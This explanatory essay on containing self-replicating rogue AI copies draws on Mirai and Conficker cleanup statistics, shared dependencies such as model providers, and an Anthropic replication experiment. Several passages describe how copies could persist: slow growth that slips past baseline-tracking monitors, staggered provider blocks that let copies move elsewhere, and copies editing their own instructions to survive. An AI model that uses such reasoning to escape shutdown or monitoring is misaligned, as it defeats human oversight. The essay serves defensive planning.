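A provider can use two partial lists of infections to estimate how many it is missing. The outside organisation reported 658 infected addresses on the provider's networks over the whole study. The researchers' decoy devices recorded 512, of which 281 were also among the 658. So the reports included 55% of the infections that the decoys found. If the two sources were independent, the 658 would be about 55% of all infections, for a total of roughly 1,200, with about 310 on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both sources are most likely to find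 the devices that scan most actively.

Mirai persisted despite high clearance rates. Its source code was public, so others could release new versions. About five years after the first outbreak, *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) still counted its variants among the dominant types of malware on IoT devices.

### Conficker after its authors lost control

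The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, kept spreading after defenders had cut most of it off from its creators. Infected Windows computers tried 250 new web addresses every day to look for instructions, and the creators needed to register only one of them. A group of companies and researchers therefore tried to register or block every address in advance. Like responders trying to stop every copy of an agent, they could fail by missing just one. If each block independently had a 99.9% chance of holding, there was a 78% chance that all 250 would hold on a given day, but only a 17% chance that every block would hold for a week.

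The group mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the worm's creators update some of the machines (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, 2015). The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

Even without instructions, the worm kept infecting computers. In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the defenders had taken over the addresses. Asghari and colleagues measured the decline in 62 countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 77 weeks. Six years after the outbreak, nearly a million machines were still infected. At the median rate, going from a million to one would take about 30 years.

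If that decline reflects removal alone, removal at the same rate could not contain a population that doubled in less than a year and a half. Conficker was much harder to remove than Mirai because it survived a restart and switched off automatic updates and antivirus programs. Owners also had little reason to act, since the worm no longer did anything they would notice. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the Windows versions most infected machines ran, so people with infected computers seem to have been less likely than others to replace their computers.

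Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help internet providers and their customers remove malware, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. They suggest that some providers may have thought a botnet without a controller was too small a threat to justify the cost of contacting customers. AI copies that did nothing conspicuous might get the same low priority, even though each copy could resume spreading later.

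### Shared dependencies

One shutdown can still stop scattered copies if they all need something that one organisation controls. Suppose 10,000 copies use the same key to call a hosted model, and revoking the key cuts them all off from the model 99.9% of the time. If responders instead had to stop each copy separately, with an independent 99.9% chance of success each time, they would stop all of them only about 0.005% of the time.

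| What the copies share | Who can cut it off | How copies could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | the model's provider | use another provider or run their own model |
| Payment account | the bank or payment company | find other money, or use machines that cost them nothing |
| Credential | the company that issued it | use a different credential |
| Control server | the hosting company, or police | act without instructions |

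The last row shows why seizing a control server often isn't enough. In 2021, police from eight countries took down the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into company networks, but it was spreading again within a year.

AI agents that copy only their files spread easily but depend heavily on hosting companies and model providers. The files that distinguish one such agent from another may take up only about 50 kilobytes. To a hosting company, a copy looks like any other small web application that calls a model, so it could run unnoticed for a long time. The model's provider is better placed to detect copies because every step the agent takes goes through its servers. It can look for many accounts with nearly identical instructions and block them together. Hosting companies could help by checking servers that call models unusually often, but many legitimate agents also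 call models that often.

A dependency that almost all copies share is much less useful than one they all share. If 1% of the copies use a second provider, blocking the first sets the population back by 6.6 doublings, the same as any other 99% clean-up. Blocking the first provider again would achieve nothing, because every remaining copy can do without it. Agents can also edit their own instructions, and each partial clean-up will make the edits that help copies survive more common, just as incomplete treatment favours resistant bacteria.

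Stopping the copies therefore depends partly on organisations acting together. If three model providers block the copies a week apart, the copies can move to another provider each time. Blocking them at all three within the same hour would leave copies that can't run their own model with no provider to use. Companies would have to agree in advance on how to identify the copies and who can order the block, because agreeing during an incident would increase response latency.

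### Copies that carry their weights

Self-contained copies, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, have no model provider that could cut them off. They still need electricity, processors and a network connection, but when the copies run on scattered machines, a different person or company controls these resources for each one.

A self-contained copy can also be fragile if it needs several devices at once. In Anthropic's experiment, one model ran across 15 television boxes. If owners cleared each box at the rate of the Mirai customers who received no notification, a group of 15 would lose one about every 17 hours, or about every nine hours with quarantine. Setting up a model on slow hardware took more than a day, so most groups would lose a box before setup finished. The copy would have to replace lost devices continually or keep spare ones.

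Such a lineage is this fragile only if its machines are as easy to clear as devices infected with Mirai. At Conficker's median rate of decline, a group of 15 machines would lose one only about every seven weeks. Whether an infection survives a restart could therefore affect the lineage's survival more than how fast it copies.

### Why slow copying can be as hard to contain

Slow copying gives defenders more time, but that may not help if they also take longer to notice. Suppose one lineage doubles every 45 minutes and another every three days. If each copy were equally likely to be noticed in any given hour, defenders would find the slow lineage while it was much smaller. But copies that spread slowly cause less traffic per day, and they may run on household devices that nobody monitors. If the chance per hour that a copy exposes the lineage falls in proportion to the growth rate, both lineages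 reach the same average size before detection. Both might start 100 new copies before they are detected, the fast one in five hours and the slow one in 20 days.

Monitors that look for sudden changes are especially likely to miss slow growth. A rule that alerts when activity grows by half within a week would miss any lineage with a doubling time longer than 12 days. A lineage that doubles every month grows by only about 18% a week, which could look like ordinary variation. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline to match recent activity, it may never raise an alert.

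Slow copying should help defenders after detection. In a 24-hour response, the slow lineage grows by 26%, while the fast one has time for 32 doublings. But defenders lose much of that advantage if the copies are in thousands of homes and take weeks to remove. The slow lineage's three-day doubling time is shorter than the 3.8-day threshold for the Mirai quarantine, so the lineage would keep growing during the clean-up.

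### Whether a rogue population could persist

Zhou and Freeman, who wrote Anthropic's report, think defenders should try to stop slow replicators from spreading but also prepare for a world where "they are here to stay", NDTV reports. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, and that nobody could then shut it down, according to Futurism. A complete shutdown would be very unlikely if responders had to stop thousands of copies separately. But the population would persist only if copies started replacements at least as fast as people removed them. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic likewise expects a slow network to keep growing if compromised devices infect enough others, which means R has to be above 1.

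Sceptics mostly doubt that such a population could form. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that some security experts argue models are too big to move around efficiently and couldn't find enough computing power to run independently. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the report interesting but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. An expert quoted by Live Science thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate itself, and is more worried about human attackers.

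These objections concern how fast copies can multiply, whereas Anthropic's warning is largely about how hard they would be to remove, so both could be right. Tom's Hardware points out that models small enough for cheap devices can't yet reliably complete the copying sequence, which is a strong reason to doubt that household devices could sustain a population now. That reason weakens as small models improve, but their improvement would not make people clean their devices any faster.

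To rent a server legitimately, a copy has to pass the checks that hosting companies run on new customers to keep out bots, and then it has to keep paying.

Defenders may also be able to learn from failed attempts. While R is below 1, a lineage that starts with one copy totals 1/(1 − R) copies on average, including the first, before it dies out. That is two copies if R is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9, so failures should become larger and easier to notice as R approaches 1. Early agents may all rely on the same hosting company or weakness, which would give defenders a shared dependency to remove.

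But this works only if R rises gradually and someone investigates the failures. A much better open model could raise R from 0.5 to 2 at once, and failed attempts on household devices might leave no record that anyone reads. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Cyprus Mail that nobody yet knows how likely AI models are to spread on their own, but that the chance isn't zero.

The harm from living with slow replicators depends on how many there are. If cleared devices can be infected again, the population levels off at M(1 − d/r), where M is the number of usable devices, r is the growth rate and d is the removal rate. With a doubling time of two days in the absence of removals, copies would occupy about 72% of usable devices at the clearance rate without notification, and about 48% if quarantine reached every infection. If cleared devices mostly stayed clean, as they did for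 the Mirai customers, the population would decline as it ran out of targets.

Making devices more secure reduces M. Britain already prohibits default passwords on new connected devices, and Anthropic recommends such rules alongside quarantine. If copies spend most of their time searching at random for devices, halving M also halves r. Together with universal quarantine, that would be just enough to make this population die out. But if copies spend most of their time setting up the model, as they probably would on cheap hardware, r would hardly change and the standing population would only halve.

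Quarantine on that scale would also be expensive. About half of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study called the provider's help desk, and some threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider bears those costs, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks, so Çetin and colleagues expect providers to have little incentive to expand quarantine.
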